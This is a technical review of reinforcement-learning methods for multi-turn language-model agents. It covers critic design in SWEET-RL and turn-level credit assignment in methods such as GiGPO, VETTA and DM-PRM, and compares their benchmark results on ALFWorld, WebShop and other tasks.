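In the 2025 paper that introduced SWEET-RL, Zhou and colleagues concluded that multi-turn agents trained with off-the-shelf deep reinforcement learning can generalise poorly to new tasks. They think the usual way of building a critic, or learned value function, is partly responsible. Their main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

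### The argument from pretraining

A language model's last layer, its language-model head, turns the model's internal representation of the text into a probability for each possible next token. To make a critic, developers usually replace this head with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network keeps what it learned in pretraining, but the new head starts from random weights and has to learn from the agent's trajectories alone which situations are promising. Zhou and colleagues argue that this training is so unlike next-word prediction that a critic trained on little data makes poor use of the model's knowledge and misjudges unfamiliar tasks.

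Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, had already made a fuller version of this argument. A pretrained model starts with sensible probabilities for many actions, such as rating "open the fridge" far above "open the lettuce". A value head keeps the representations behind those probabilities but discards the probabilities themselves. Hong and colleagues separately blame temporal-difference learning, in which the targets move as the critic changes, because fitting a number to moving targets is unstable in large networks.

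Their remedy stores the values in the token probabilities themselves. Training uses the ordinary imitation loss, but weights each recorded action $a$ by its estimated value $w$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability that the model learns is then roughly

$$\hat{p}(a \mid h) \approx w(h, a)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid h)$$

where $\pi_\beta(a \mid h)$ is how often the recorded agent took that action after history $h$. If it did so half the time and the action is worth 0.8, the learned probability is about 0.4, and dividing by 0.5 recovers the value. This needs no new head. SWEET-RL also keeps the original head, but it learns advantages instead of values.

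### ColBench

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on ColBench, a benchmark they built, in which an agent works with a simulated collaborator. In the backend tasks, the agent must write a Python function of up to 50 lines from a description that leaves out most of the requirements. It can question the collaborator, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that has the reference code and answers briefly in plain language. After at most 10 rounds, the agent submits its code, which earns a reward of 1 if it passes all 10 hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

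In one task, the model must write a function that decides whether a government should recognise a tribe. The description does not mention that the reference code requires 25% ancestry and three particular documents, or that it accepts any tribe already marked as recognised. The untrained 8B model asked two rounds of questions and then submitted a wrong answer. After SWEET-RL training, the model asked questions for longer, but its code still left out the 25% threshold.

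A Llama model generated 10,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks from excerpts of internet text. Every method learned from the same fixed set of 15,000 trajectories, which the untrained 8B model produced on the training tasks. If that model succeeded as often on the training tasks as on the test tasks, only about 3,400 of these trajectories were successes, so the data were limited.

In the frontend tasks, the agent writes a web page instead of a function. It submits drafts, and a vision-language model describes how each one differs from a reference page. The final score is the similarity between images of the agent's page and the reference page.

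### How SWEET-RL works

Training has two stages. The first produces a critic, which receives the reference solution $c$ as well as the conversation. For each comparison, it needs two recorded trajectories of the same task, $\tau^+$ with the higher reward and $\tau^-$ with the lower. The critic assigns an advantage $A_\theta(h_t, a_t, c)$ to every turn, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{critic}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \Big[\sum_{t} A_\theta(h_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \sum_{t} A_\theta(h_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big]\Big)$$

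This is the Bradley-Terry loss, which comes from a standard model of paired comparisons. In that model, the chance that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores. The loss falls as the better trajectory's total rises relative to the other's.

The totals are meaningful because of a simple identity. If the environment's replies are deterministic, the advantage of a turn is the reward for that turn plus the value of the next situation minus the value of the current one. Adding these up over a trajectory cancels all the intermediate values:

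$$\sum_t A(h_t, a_t, c) = R(\tau) - V(h_1, c)$$

Both trajectories start from the same task, so $V(h_1, c)$ cancels too, and comparing total advantages is the same as comparing rewards. In ColBench the collaborator is a language model whose replies can vary, so a lucky reply adds noise and the identity holds only on average. The loss constrains only the totals, so the critic divides credit between turns based on patterns it finds across many trajectories.

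The critic is itself a language model with its original head. Its advantage for a response of $L$ tokens is

$$A_\theta(h_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid h_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid h_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}$$

where $a_t^l$ is the $l$-th token and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, as in DPO. If the critic gives every token 1.2 times the probability that the frozen copy does, the advantage is $\log 1.2 \approx 0.18$. If it gives every token 0.8 times the probability, the advantage is about −0.22. Dividing by $L$ stops the length of a response from dominating its score.

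In the second stage, the policy writes 16 candidate responses for each turn, without access to the reference solution, and the critic ranks them. Training then draws one response from the top half and one from the bottom half, and applies the DPO loss to this pair rather than to a pair of whole trajectories.

This stage needs no further conversations with the collaborator. Zhou and colleagues prove that giving a critic extra information does not bias a policy-gradient update. The proof does not cover the DPO update they use, but a similar intuition applies. Someone who knows the answer can better judge whether a question was worth asking.

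### What happens without the language-model head

The table gives the backend results for the 8B model, in per cent. Multi-turn DPO compares whole trajectories and uses no critic.

| Method | Success rate | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No training (zero-shot) | 22.4 | 34.2 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 28.2 | 40.9 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4 | 48.0 |
| Full SWEET-RL | 40.4 | 56.8 |
| SWEET-RL with a regression head | 36.2 | 45.3 |
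| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2 | 44.0 |
| SWEET-RL without length normalisation | 3.6 | 4.2 |

SWEET-RL and GPT-4o both scored 40.4%. SWEET-RL's lead over multi-turn DPO was similar for a 70-billion-parameter model. Without length normalisation, training collapsed as the agent wrote shorter and shorter responses.

The regression head is the most direct test of the argument about pretraining. It averages the model's representations over all tokens and converts the result to a number. This change lowered the success rate by 4.2 points and the share of tests passed by 11.5 points. With 1,000 test tasks, the standard error of a difference between two success rates is about 2 points, so the evidence for a drop in success is suggestive, and the evidence for a drop in tests passed is much stronger.

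The reward counted only complete solutions, and by that measure the agent trained with the new regression-head critic still did slightly better than multi-turn DPO, which uses no critic. It passed fewer tests overall because, on the tasks it failed, it passed only about 14% of the tests, compared with 21% for multi-turn DPO and 28% for full SWEET-RL.

Removing the reference solution lowered the success rate by 9.2 points, more than twice the drop from changing the head. The resulting agent did worse than one trained with multi-turn DPO, which uses no critic, even though the critic kept its language-model head. Zhou and colleagues did not test a regression head without the reference solution, which would have shown whether the two effects are independent.

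The frontend tasks also provide some evidence against the argument. Their reference solutions are images, so the critic is a vision-language model with a regression head. It still raised the win rate against GPT-4o to 48.2%, compared with 42.8% for multi-turn DPO, a gain almost as large as in the backend tasks.

A further experiment compared critics without training the policy. At each turn, the untrained 8B model proposed several responses and a critic picked one. SWEET-RL's critic improved the results more than an ordinary value function did, although both were given the reference solution. The value function predicted a 97% chance of success for one confusingly worded question asked in the second of ten rounds. The value function differed from SWEET-RL's critic in its head, its loss and its target (it predicted success instead of comparing trajectories), so its weaker performance can't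 be attributed to the head alone. Nor can the instability of regression be the whole explanation, because the value function used a classification loss.

SWEET-RL's critic needed a fair amount of data. With 3,000 training samples, the method did worse than multi-turn DPO, and it did better only with more. If keeping the language-model head made good use of pretraining, we might expect it to help most when data are scarcest.

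### What the experiment leaves open about generalisation

Poor results on new tasks may come from a critic that is accurate on the training tasks but not on new ones, which is a failure to generalise, or from one that is inaccurate on both. Zhou and colleagues report no success rates or critic errors on the training tasks, so their results can't show which is the case. They observe that rejection fine-tuning often teaches the model to "memorize" solutions, but a score of 28.2% on test tasks doesn't show this without a training score for comparison.

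The test tasks come from the same generator as the training tasks and use the same collaborator and rules. They are new tasks rather than unseen environments, so the results don't bear directly on losses like those Liu and colleagues found between ALFWorld and WebShop.

The conclusion about off-the-shelf deep reinforcement learning is also broader than the experiments behind it. Zhou and colleagues excluded PPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, because both need new conversations during training, and conversations with real people are expensive. That was sensible for their problem, but training a critic on a fixed set of old trajectories is harder than training it on a continuing supply of new data from the current agent. Most of the agents in the previous section trained on new attempts.

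### Log-probabilities can generalise worse

Reward models are networks that score complete responses. SWEET-RL's advantage formula closely resembles a known type of reward model that scores a response by its log-probability ratio. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this type with the usual type, which has a new linear head. Both types started from the same six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and learned from the same pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each type ranked correctly.

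| Trained on | Tested on | Linear head | Log-probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New examples of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

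The new head was usually as good or better unless the subject changed. Razin and colleagues trace this to what each type learns from a training pair. Suppose that training updates only the final layer. One step on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ then changes the linear head's score for some other response $\bar{y}$ in proportion to

$$\langle \mathbf{h}_{\bar{y}},\; \mathbf{h}_{y^+} - \mathbf{h}_{y^-} \rangle$$

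where $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's representation of a response together with its prompt. A paraphrase of $y^+$ has a similar representation, so its score rises too. The change in a log-probability ratio also depends on which exact tokens the responses share, and the score of a paraphrase can even fall. In a small experiment, both types learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. On paraphrased answers the linear head stayed at 100% accuracy and the log-probability ratio fell to about 2%.

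ColBench's test tasks are closest to the "same kind" rows, where the linear head did as well or better, yet in ColBench the log-probability ratio did better. The critic's access to the reference solution may explain the difference. A critic that has the hidden code can raise the probability of questions that mention its contents, which makes sensitivity to exact words an advantage. Neither paper tests this explanation, and Razin and colleagues studied only single responses. Their results do count against a general rule that keeping the language-model head improves generalisation.

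### An older finding: values need more information than actions

Research on video games provides a reason to distrust critics that is unrelated to pretraining. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) used Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. They describe two levels of the game Ninja that start with equivalent scenes but different backgrounds. The best action in both is to move right, but a trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50.

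The reward of 10 comes at the end and loses value with each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the opening scene is worth $10 \times 0.99^{24} \approx 7.9$ in the short level and $10 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 6.1$ in the long one. The scene doesn't show how long the level is, so a critic can predict both values correctly only by identifying the levels, perhaps from their backgrounds. Identifying these levels doesn't help the critic in a new one, and a policy doesn't need to identify them at all.

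Agents of this kind usually used a single network for both the policy and the values, so features that identified levels could also affect which action the agent chose. Raileanu and Fergus separated the two networks and trained the policy network to predict advantages as a side task, because an advantage depends less than a value does on how much of the level remains. They trained on 200 levels of each game. On new levels, their method scored 162 and the best competing method scored 152, on a scale where PPO scores 100. On the training levels, the competing method scored higher, 145 to 131.

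They also found that PPO agents trained on more levels had larger critic errors but did better on new levels. This fits their account but is weak evidence for it, because more levels are harder to memorise in any case. A comparison between versions of their method gives stronger evidence. The agent did worse on new levels when one network predicted both values and advantages than when separate networks did.

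Only part of this carries over to language models. PPO's critic for a language model is usually a separate network, so the features it needs can't directly harm the policy. But predicting values still requires more information than choosing actions. In ColBench, the best first move is nearly always to ask a question, whereas the chance of success depends on how complex the hidden function is. A value function has to estimate that difficulty, but an advantage function doesn't, because the difficulty is subtracted out. This supports SWEET-RL's choice to learn advantages directly, regardless of which head the critic has.

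### Critics that misjudge familiar tasks

Later measurements suggest that language-model critics are often inaccurate even on the kind of task they trained on. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) examined PPO's critic in single-turn mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, estimating the true value of each partial solution by having the model complete it 256 times. The critic's predictions explained 70 to 90% of the variation in rewards, which is normally a sign of good training. Yet its accuracy at picking the best of five possible next steps was close to chance for most of the training run. A critic whose predictions mainly reflect how hard the problem is would produce both results, because all five steps belong to the same problem.

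The critic's errors grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the early steps, which resemble the training data, and generalised poorly to the more varied later ones. When they replaced the critic with averages over sampled continuations, the model reached higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy. This result links the critic to the policy's generalisation more directly than the ColBench results do. It doesn't show that memorisation was the cause, since a critic that was wrong for another reason might do the same harm.

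Making the critic larger doesn't seem to help. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed 8B model would solve maths problems. With an ordinary value head, the error was about the same at every size and varied a lot between random seeds. They also tried a critic that kept its language-model head, reasoned in writing and gave a score from 0 to 10. Its error was 20% lower on problems like those in training and 49% lower on questions from other sciences.

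Shan and colleagues explain this differently, though it seems to support Zhou and colleagues. They argue that some values are too hard to compute in a single pass through the network, and that written reasoning provides the missing computation. Their explanation can't account for the success of SWEET-RL's critic, which doesn't reason in writing. The ordinary critic didn't clearly fail on unfamiliar material. Its mean squared error was 0.058 on the science questions and 0.067 on the familiar problems, though the true values may vary less in one set than in the other.

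Pretrained knowledge also has limits on this prediction task. GPT-5, which was not trained for it, had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8B critic. The value depends both on whether a solution is on the right track and on how well the model producing it will continue.

For multi-turn tasks, the clearest evidence comes from Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve Sudoku puzzles by filling in one cell per turn. The model earned less reward with an ordinary critic than with GRPO's group average, and it earned the most with a critic that had the same kind of head as the ordinary one but also received the solved grid. These rewards were measured during training, so the ordinary critic's weakness was not a failure on unseen tasks. Judging a half-filled grid is nearly as hard as solving it unless the critic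 has the solution. In ColBench, too, access to the reference solution mattered more for success than the type of head.

Venkatraman and colleagues also combined the two estimates, giving the critic more weight as its predictions improved. Of all their tasks, Sudoku ended with the highest weight on the critic, even though relying on the critic alone had worked worst there. They suspect that relying on a poor critic early in training hampers the policy's first improvements, and that this effect compounds and slows later progress. Their critics had only 20 steps of training before the policy began to learn.

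The amount of data may matter as much as the critic's design. *ProAct* (2026) attributes noisy critics to how slowly language-model agents gather experience, whereas the small networks of older deep reinforcement learning can collect millions of steps quickly. New value heads can work well when fresh data keep arriving. In *ArCHer*, a year before SWEET-RL, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) trained a critic to score whole turns, using both old conversations and new ones that the agent kept collecting. They report needing about a hundredth as many samples as methods like PPO. In separate tests, their method also benefited from larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. *VETTA* (2026) reports that a critic with separate value heads for turns and tokens beat methods without critics on four multi-turn benchmarks.

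Chen and colleagues' AppWorld results come closest to testing the original claim in agents trained on fresh attempts. PPO with a learned critic gained 11.6 points on ordinary held-out tasks but only 5.4 on the challenge tasks with unfamiliar apps, so less than half of the gain carried over. The two methods without critics, LOOP and GRPO, kept 77% and 98% of their gains. We would expect this pattern if critics generalise poorly. But PPO's training was also less stable, so its agent may have learned less that was useful on any task.

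## The view that rewards are credited to the wrong turns

LOOP and GRPO have no learned critic, so they avoid its errors, but they give every turn in a trajectory the same advantage. Training therefore discourages sound turns in failed attempts and encourages useless turns in successful ones. Several newer methods try to identify which turns deserve credit, and they usually raise success on new tasks in the training environment. There appear to be no published tests of whether they help in unseen environments.

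### One score for ten turns

In a GRPO group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, each failure gets an advantage of −0.58. Suppose one of the failures took ten turns, and the agent's only mistake was to leave the washed lettuce in a cabinet. All ten turns get the same advantage, so the update lowers the probability of the mistake and also of the nine good decisions, including finding and washing the lettuce.

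This is mostly a problem of noise. Attempts in which the agent washes the lettuce succeed more often than attempts in which it doesn't, so the average advantage of washing is positive over enough attempts. But tasks with more turns require more attempts. Suppose each turn adds or subtracts one point with equal chance, and the agent is told only the total. In a ten-turn attempt, the other nine turns add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{9} = 3$ to the score that training uses to judge any one turn. In a fifty-turn attempt, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{49} = 7$. Noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so the longer task needs 49/9, or about 5.4, times as many attempts to judge a turn equally well.

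ALFWorld tasks are usually limited to 50 turns, and software tasks can be longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) cites one software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The environment also adds noise, because its replies are partly outside the agent's control. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give this noise as one reason why GRPO is unstable over many turns. When they trained models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in WebShop and Sokoban, GRPO runs often collapsed abruptly.

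GRPO gets no information about the task from a group in which every attempt fails, and such groups are common early in training. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 groups of eight attempts at a time. In the first round, all eight attempts failed in 9 of the 16 groups in ALFWorld and in 14 of the 16 in WebShop.

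### Why this might harm generalisation

Noise explains slow learning but does not by itself explain poor generalisation. If the one successful attempt happened to begin with an unnecessary trip to the fridge, training reinforces that trip along with washing the lettuce. When attempts are limited, a few such accidental actions will coincide with success often enough to persist. They do little harm in the training kitchens, so later training does little to remove them, but in another environment they may waste turns or do real damage. An agent with precise credit would learn only the actions that caused its successes, which should transfer better to new environments.

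This view does not account for behaviour that leads to success only in the training environment. For example, relying on BabyAI's list of valid actions earns reward in BabyAI, so even perfect credit assignment would reinforce it. We therefore expect precise credit assignment to help more on new tasks in the same environment, where the causes of success stay the same, than in unseen environments.

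Coarse credit also doesn't prevent generalisation to new tasks. Xi and colleagues' agents and the critic-free agents in AppWorld all trained with a shared advantage, and most of their gains carried over.

### Learning a value for each turn

One way to separate good turns from bad is to predict the chance of success before and after each of them. ArCHer, the 2024 method of Zhou and colleagues, does this with two learned estimates. $Q(h_t, a_t)$ is the value of giving response $a_t$ after history $h_t$, and $V(h_t)$ is the value of the history before the agent responds. Training moves them towards

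$$Q(h_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}), \qquad V(h_t) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[Q(h_t, a)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The difference $Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)$ is the turn's advantage. The model receives it as a single reward at the end of the response, and an ordinary policy-gradient method then adjusts the tokens.

Estimating value once per turn, rather than once per token, shortens the chain of estimates through which the final reward must pass from thousands of tokens to perhaps ten turns. ILQL, an older method that estimates a value for every token, took more than ten days to converge on one of the ArCHer tasks, while filtered behavioural cloning took less than a day.

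Turn-PPO applies the idea to PPO. When developers use PPO for language models, they normally treat every token as a separate action. Within a response, each step adds one token to the history, but the step from the end of one response to the start of the next adds a whole observation. Li and colleagues argue that a critic facing both kinds of step drifts towards an average of the two and estimates neither well. Their critic makes one prediction per turn, after reading the latest observation. Without discounting, the simplest estimate of a turn's advantage is

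$$A_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

and for the last turn it is $R(\tau) - V(h_t)$. Suppose the critic predicts a 0.30 chance of success at the start of the lettuce task, 0.28 after the agent finds no lettuce in the fridge, and 0.70 after it sees one on the table. The trip to the fridge gets −0.02 and the trip to the table gets +0.42. (In practice the method also blends in the differences from later turns.) A single attempt is enough to tell the two turns apart, but only if the critic's predictions are accurate, which is often the difficulty.

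*VETTA*, from October 2026, also distinguishes between the tokens in a response. Its critic has one head for turns and one for tokens, and the advantage of token $j$ in turn $t$ is

$$A_{t,j} = A_t^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{t,j}^{\text{tok}} - \bar{A}_t^{\text{tok}}\right)$$

where $\bar{A}_t^{\text{tok}}$ is the average token advantage in that response and $\alpha$ sets how much the tokens matter. Subtracting the average ensures that the token part can't change the total credit for the turn. This mattered a lot in WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding the two advantages without subtracting the average gave a success rate of 55.0%, and subtracting it gave 72.8%.

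In one successful ALFWorld attempt, the agent had to look at a book under a desk lamp. Its three turns got advantages of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88. In the command that picked up the book, the word "take" got 0.18 more than the turn as a whole, while "from" got 0.70 less for no obvious reason. The paper notes that, with its settings, these differences come only from changes in the critic's predictions and don't measure what another word would have achieved.

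The best value of $\alpha$ depends on the environment. Raising it from 1 to 3 increased WebShop success from 59.7% to 73.8% but cut ALFWorld success from 91.9% to 79.8%. A developer with a new environment would have to try several values to find the right one.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO assigns credit to individual turns without a critic. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) noticed that several attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. If the agent made different choices there, GiGPO can compare the results of those choices directly.

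For a turn $t$ in an attempt with $T$ turns and a single final reward, let

$$Z_t = \gamma^{T-t} R(\tau)$$

This is the final reward, shrunk a little for each turn still to come. GiGPO collects all the turns in the group that began from the same state $x$, and gives each one a step advantage

$$A_t^{\text{step}} = \frac{Z_t - \bar{Z}(x)}{F}$$

where $\bar{Z}(x)$ is the average of $Z$ over those turns and $F$ is either their standard deviation or simply 1. The full advantage is $A_t = A(\tau) + \omega A_t^{\text{step}}$, where $A(\tau)$ is the usual comparison of whole attempts and $\omega$ is normally 1.

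Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two attempts in WebShop that reach the same results page. In the first attempt, the agent opens the second item, finds it is wrong, goes back to the results and opens the first item, which is right. In the second attempt, it clicks to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose the agent in the first attempt buys the item on its next turn, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and $F$ is 1 for both comparisons. The average $Z$ on the results page is then about 0.60, and the two whole attempts get +0.5 and −0.5.

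| Choice on the results page | $Z_t$ | Step advantage | Full advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first item (right) | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.85 |
| Open the second item (wrong) | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 | −1.10 |

Choosing the right item gets only slightly more credit than choosing the wrong one, because both choices belong to an attempt that succeeded and only the discount for wasted turns separates their credit. A larger group would help if other agents in it opened the wrong item and bought it.

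The calculation adds only about half a second to a six-minute training round, but it depends on states repeating exactly. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* that between 30% and 36% of the turns in ALFWorld had no matching state, so GiGPO gave them no step advantage. If no states repeat, GiGPO is equivalent to GRPO.

Fang and colleagues' own method, ProxMO, also uses near matches. It compares each turn with turns from the other attempts, and gives more weight to those that share more distinctive words with it. With their settings, a state with a similarity of 0.8 counts about a seventh as much as an identical one. When no other turn is very similar, this helps little, because the formula also includes the turn itself in the average. If the turns from the seven other attempts all have a similarity of 0.5, the turn's own result makes up about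 95% of its baseline, so almost no signal is left. ProxMO also adjusts the advantages of whole attempts for the difficulty of the task, but with the published settings this changes them by at most 2.3%, so it is unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

Even an exact match may be misleading, because two agents can reach the same page with different information if one has already checked the other products. According to Zhang, a sound comparison would restore the full situation before a turn, run both the action taken and an alternative from there, and compare the average rewards under the same rules for continuing. Without this, a log of text and outcomes may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an unrecorded fact always determines which of two buttons an agent presses, and every attempt succeeds. The log can't show what the other button would have done in each attempt,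 so either button could be the better choice on average.

### Results on the standard benchmarks

The table shows success rates in per cent after 150 rounds of training. The PPO, GRPO and GiGPO figures come from Feng and colleagues, and the rest come from the papers that introduced those methods.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
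| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |
| ProxMO | 90.6 | 67.1 | 94.5 | 76.5 |
| VETTA | 91.9 | 73.8 | 95.5 | 76.0 |

Every method that assigns credit to individual turns beats GRPO by at least 9 points, but the differences between these methods are much less certain. In *VETTA*'s own comparison, Turn-PPO reached 94.3% in ALFWorld with the 7B model. VETTA scored 1.2 points higher, a difference of fewer than two of the 140 test tasks. VETTA's scores also come from one trained model per setting, tested three times, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. Zhang's survey does not rank methods across papers because their evaluations differ too much.

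The weak PPO scores provide little evidence about turn-level critics, because that version of PPO never uses the critic to pass credit from one turn to another. It places the final reward at the end of every response and computes advantages within each response separately. In the VETTA experiments, PPO's success rate in WebShop with the 7B model was 74.8% when credit could flow across turns, compared with 68.7% when it could not.

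The fixed number of training rounds is a bigger problem for the interpretation, because GRPO might reach the same level with more training if a shared advantage mainly adds noise. Xi and colleagues' 7B model scored 92.0 in ALFWorld after GRPO, far above the 77.6 in the table, although other settings differed as well. Evidently, a shared advantage doesn't prevent an agent from learning the task.

GiGPO's lead also depends on the environment and the reward. In the VETTA experiments, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model learned Sokoban from images and then played 128 new boards. With a reward only for finishing, the model solved 28.7% of the boards when trained with GRPO and 63.8% with GiGPO. With small rewards and penalties along the way, it solved 60.9% with GRPO and 47.7% with GiGPO. Training with Turn-PPO gave about 78% in both cases, while VETTA gave 84.9% with the finish-only reward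 and 80.7% with the added rewards and penalties.

### When states rarely repeat

Agents that work on a command line create and change files, so almost every observation may be unique. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on command-line tasks, including database queries and file editing. GiGPO scored lower in seven of nine comparisons with GSPO, a method related to GRPO that gives the whole trajectory one advantage. HGPO, a later method that arranges matching states in a hierarchy of groups, also scored lower than GSPO in seven of nine.

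Su and Wen's alternative, A³, compares commands instead of states. It reduces each command to its grammatical structure, ignoring details such as file paths, and groups attempts that used similar commands at the same point. It then checks whether the attempts that took one branch ended better than the others. This method doesn't need any state to repeat, but two commands with the same structure can have very different effects, as Su and Wen acknowledge. On their own set of tasks, ShellOps, an agent trained with A³ answered 46.5% of text questions correctly, compared with 25.5% for one trained with GSPO. On tasks that also required changes to files, the scores were 21.9% and 11.3%.

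They also tested the trained agents on ShellOps-Pro, a set of 150 harder tasks from outside the training distribution, with larger collections of files.

| Score on ShellOps-Pro | Up to 6 turns | Up to 8 turns | Up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 19.3 | 22.3 | 22.0 |
| GSPO | 24.4 | 24.9 | 25.5 |
| GiGPO | 27.1 | 26.3 | 25.7 |
| A³ | 22.9 | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| A³ with file selection | 29.9 | 30.5 | 31.1 |

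A³'s large lead over GSPO on the familiar kind of task disappeared here. The last row does better, but it adds file selection, a separate tool that chooses which files to show the agent before it starts and has nothing to do with credit during training. With 150 tasks, differences of two or three points between the trained agents could easily be chance. Still, the result suggests that much of what the agent learned from precise credit was specific to the training tasks.

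### New rooms in ALFWorld

Most papers report ALFWorld results only for the easier split, which has 140 tasks in familiar rooms. VETTA's scores, including those for Turn-PPO, come from this split. Fan and colleagues provide the best comparison across both splits. Their figures for a 1.5-billion-parameter model are below, in per cent.

| Method | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 |
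| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| HGPO (from its own paper) | 92.8 | 90.2 |
| DM-PRM added to GRPO | 90.0 | 92.9 |

GraphGPO builds a graph of the states that the attempts visited and assigns credit from it. DM-PRM is Fan and colleagues' own method. It sends the record of an attempt to a separate commercial model and asks, for each turn, whether that turn made progress on the task. The answer is a probability $p$, and the turn's extra credit is

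$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities for all turns in the group. Unlike GiGPO, this can tell good turns from bad when every attempt fails.

All of these improvements carry over to new rooms, so better credit assignment helps on this kind of new task. But GRPO's agent was worse in every room and lost less than 3 points in new rooms, so the shared advantage did not cause a large generalisation gap.

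Results from earlier in training give some support to the stronger claim. After 60 rounds, the DM-PRM agent succeeded in 72.1% of attempts in familiar rooms and 82.9% in new ones. The fully trained GRPO agent had a similar rate in familiar rooms, 66.3%, but only 63.7% in new ones. The 60-round figures come from single runs, but this is the closest thing to a comparison of agents that perform about equally well in familiar rooms.

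The agents' behaviour suggests that one reason is the DM-PRM agent's habit of searching new places first, which is useful in any house. When the task was to heat a cup and put it in a cabinet, the DM-PRM agent kept looking in places it had not searched and finished in nine turns. The GiGPO agent visited six places and then moved among the same six until its fifty turns ran out.

The habit may have come from the question rather than from better credit. In the question used for ALFWorld, useful new moves counted as progress, but returning to a searched place without a reason did not. Fan and colleagues also don't know what data the commercial model was trained on. DM-PRM therefore adds outside knowledge to the training, so its results can't show how much precise credit would achieve alone.

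Giving individual turns the wrong credit can be worse than giving them none. As a control, Fan and colleagues replaced the commercial model with a rule that credited any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which earned credit without advancing the task. After 60 rounds it succeeded in 5.2% of attempts in new rooms, compared with 26.4% for plain GRPO. A similar problem arose in WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases got low scores and searches got high ones, and the agent trained with the first version of DM-PRM learned to browse more and buy less. Comparing each action only with other actions of the same type fixed this.

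### New kinds of task

New rooms in ALFWorld still contain the same six kinds of chore, so a harder test leaves some kinds out of training. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that trained on four kinds and was tested on the other two. It also reports a similar test in ScienceWorld. The figures are success rates in per cent, and "new cases" means new rooms in ALFWorld and the equivalent split in ScienceWorld.

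| Method | ALFWorld, new cases | ALFWorld, new kinds of task | ScienceWorld, new cases | ScienceWorld, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1 | 29.7 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| GiGPO | 83.2 | 48.0 | 15.2 | 4.7 |
| GRPO with step scores in the reward | 85.4 | 30.5 | 31.3 | 18.0 |
| DERL | 88.3 | 76.4 | 95.3 | 31.3 |

GiGPO scored 18 points higher than GRPO on new kinds of chore in ALFWorld but 6 points lower on new kinds of experiment in ScienceWorld. Cheng and colleagues took the GiGPO figures from another paper, so differences in training may explain part of these differences in score. In ALFWorld, better credit assignment raised GiGPO's scores in both new rooms and new kinds of chore, but its score still fell 35 points from the first to the second, almost as much as GRPO's 41.

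The last two rows fit the credit-assignment view less well. Both methods score the quality of the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt, then combine these scores with the outcome into a single reward. The method in the third row takes a plain average. DERL trains a small model to write better formulas, based on how often the resulting agents succeed on training tasks set aside from the rest. Every turn in an attempt still gets the same advantage, but DERL beat GiGPO by 28 points on new chores. An agent can therefore learn to handle new chores without separate credit for each turn if the overall reward is informative enough.

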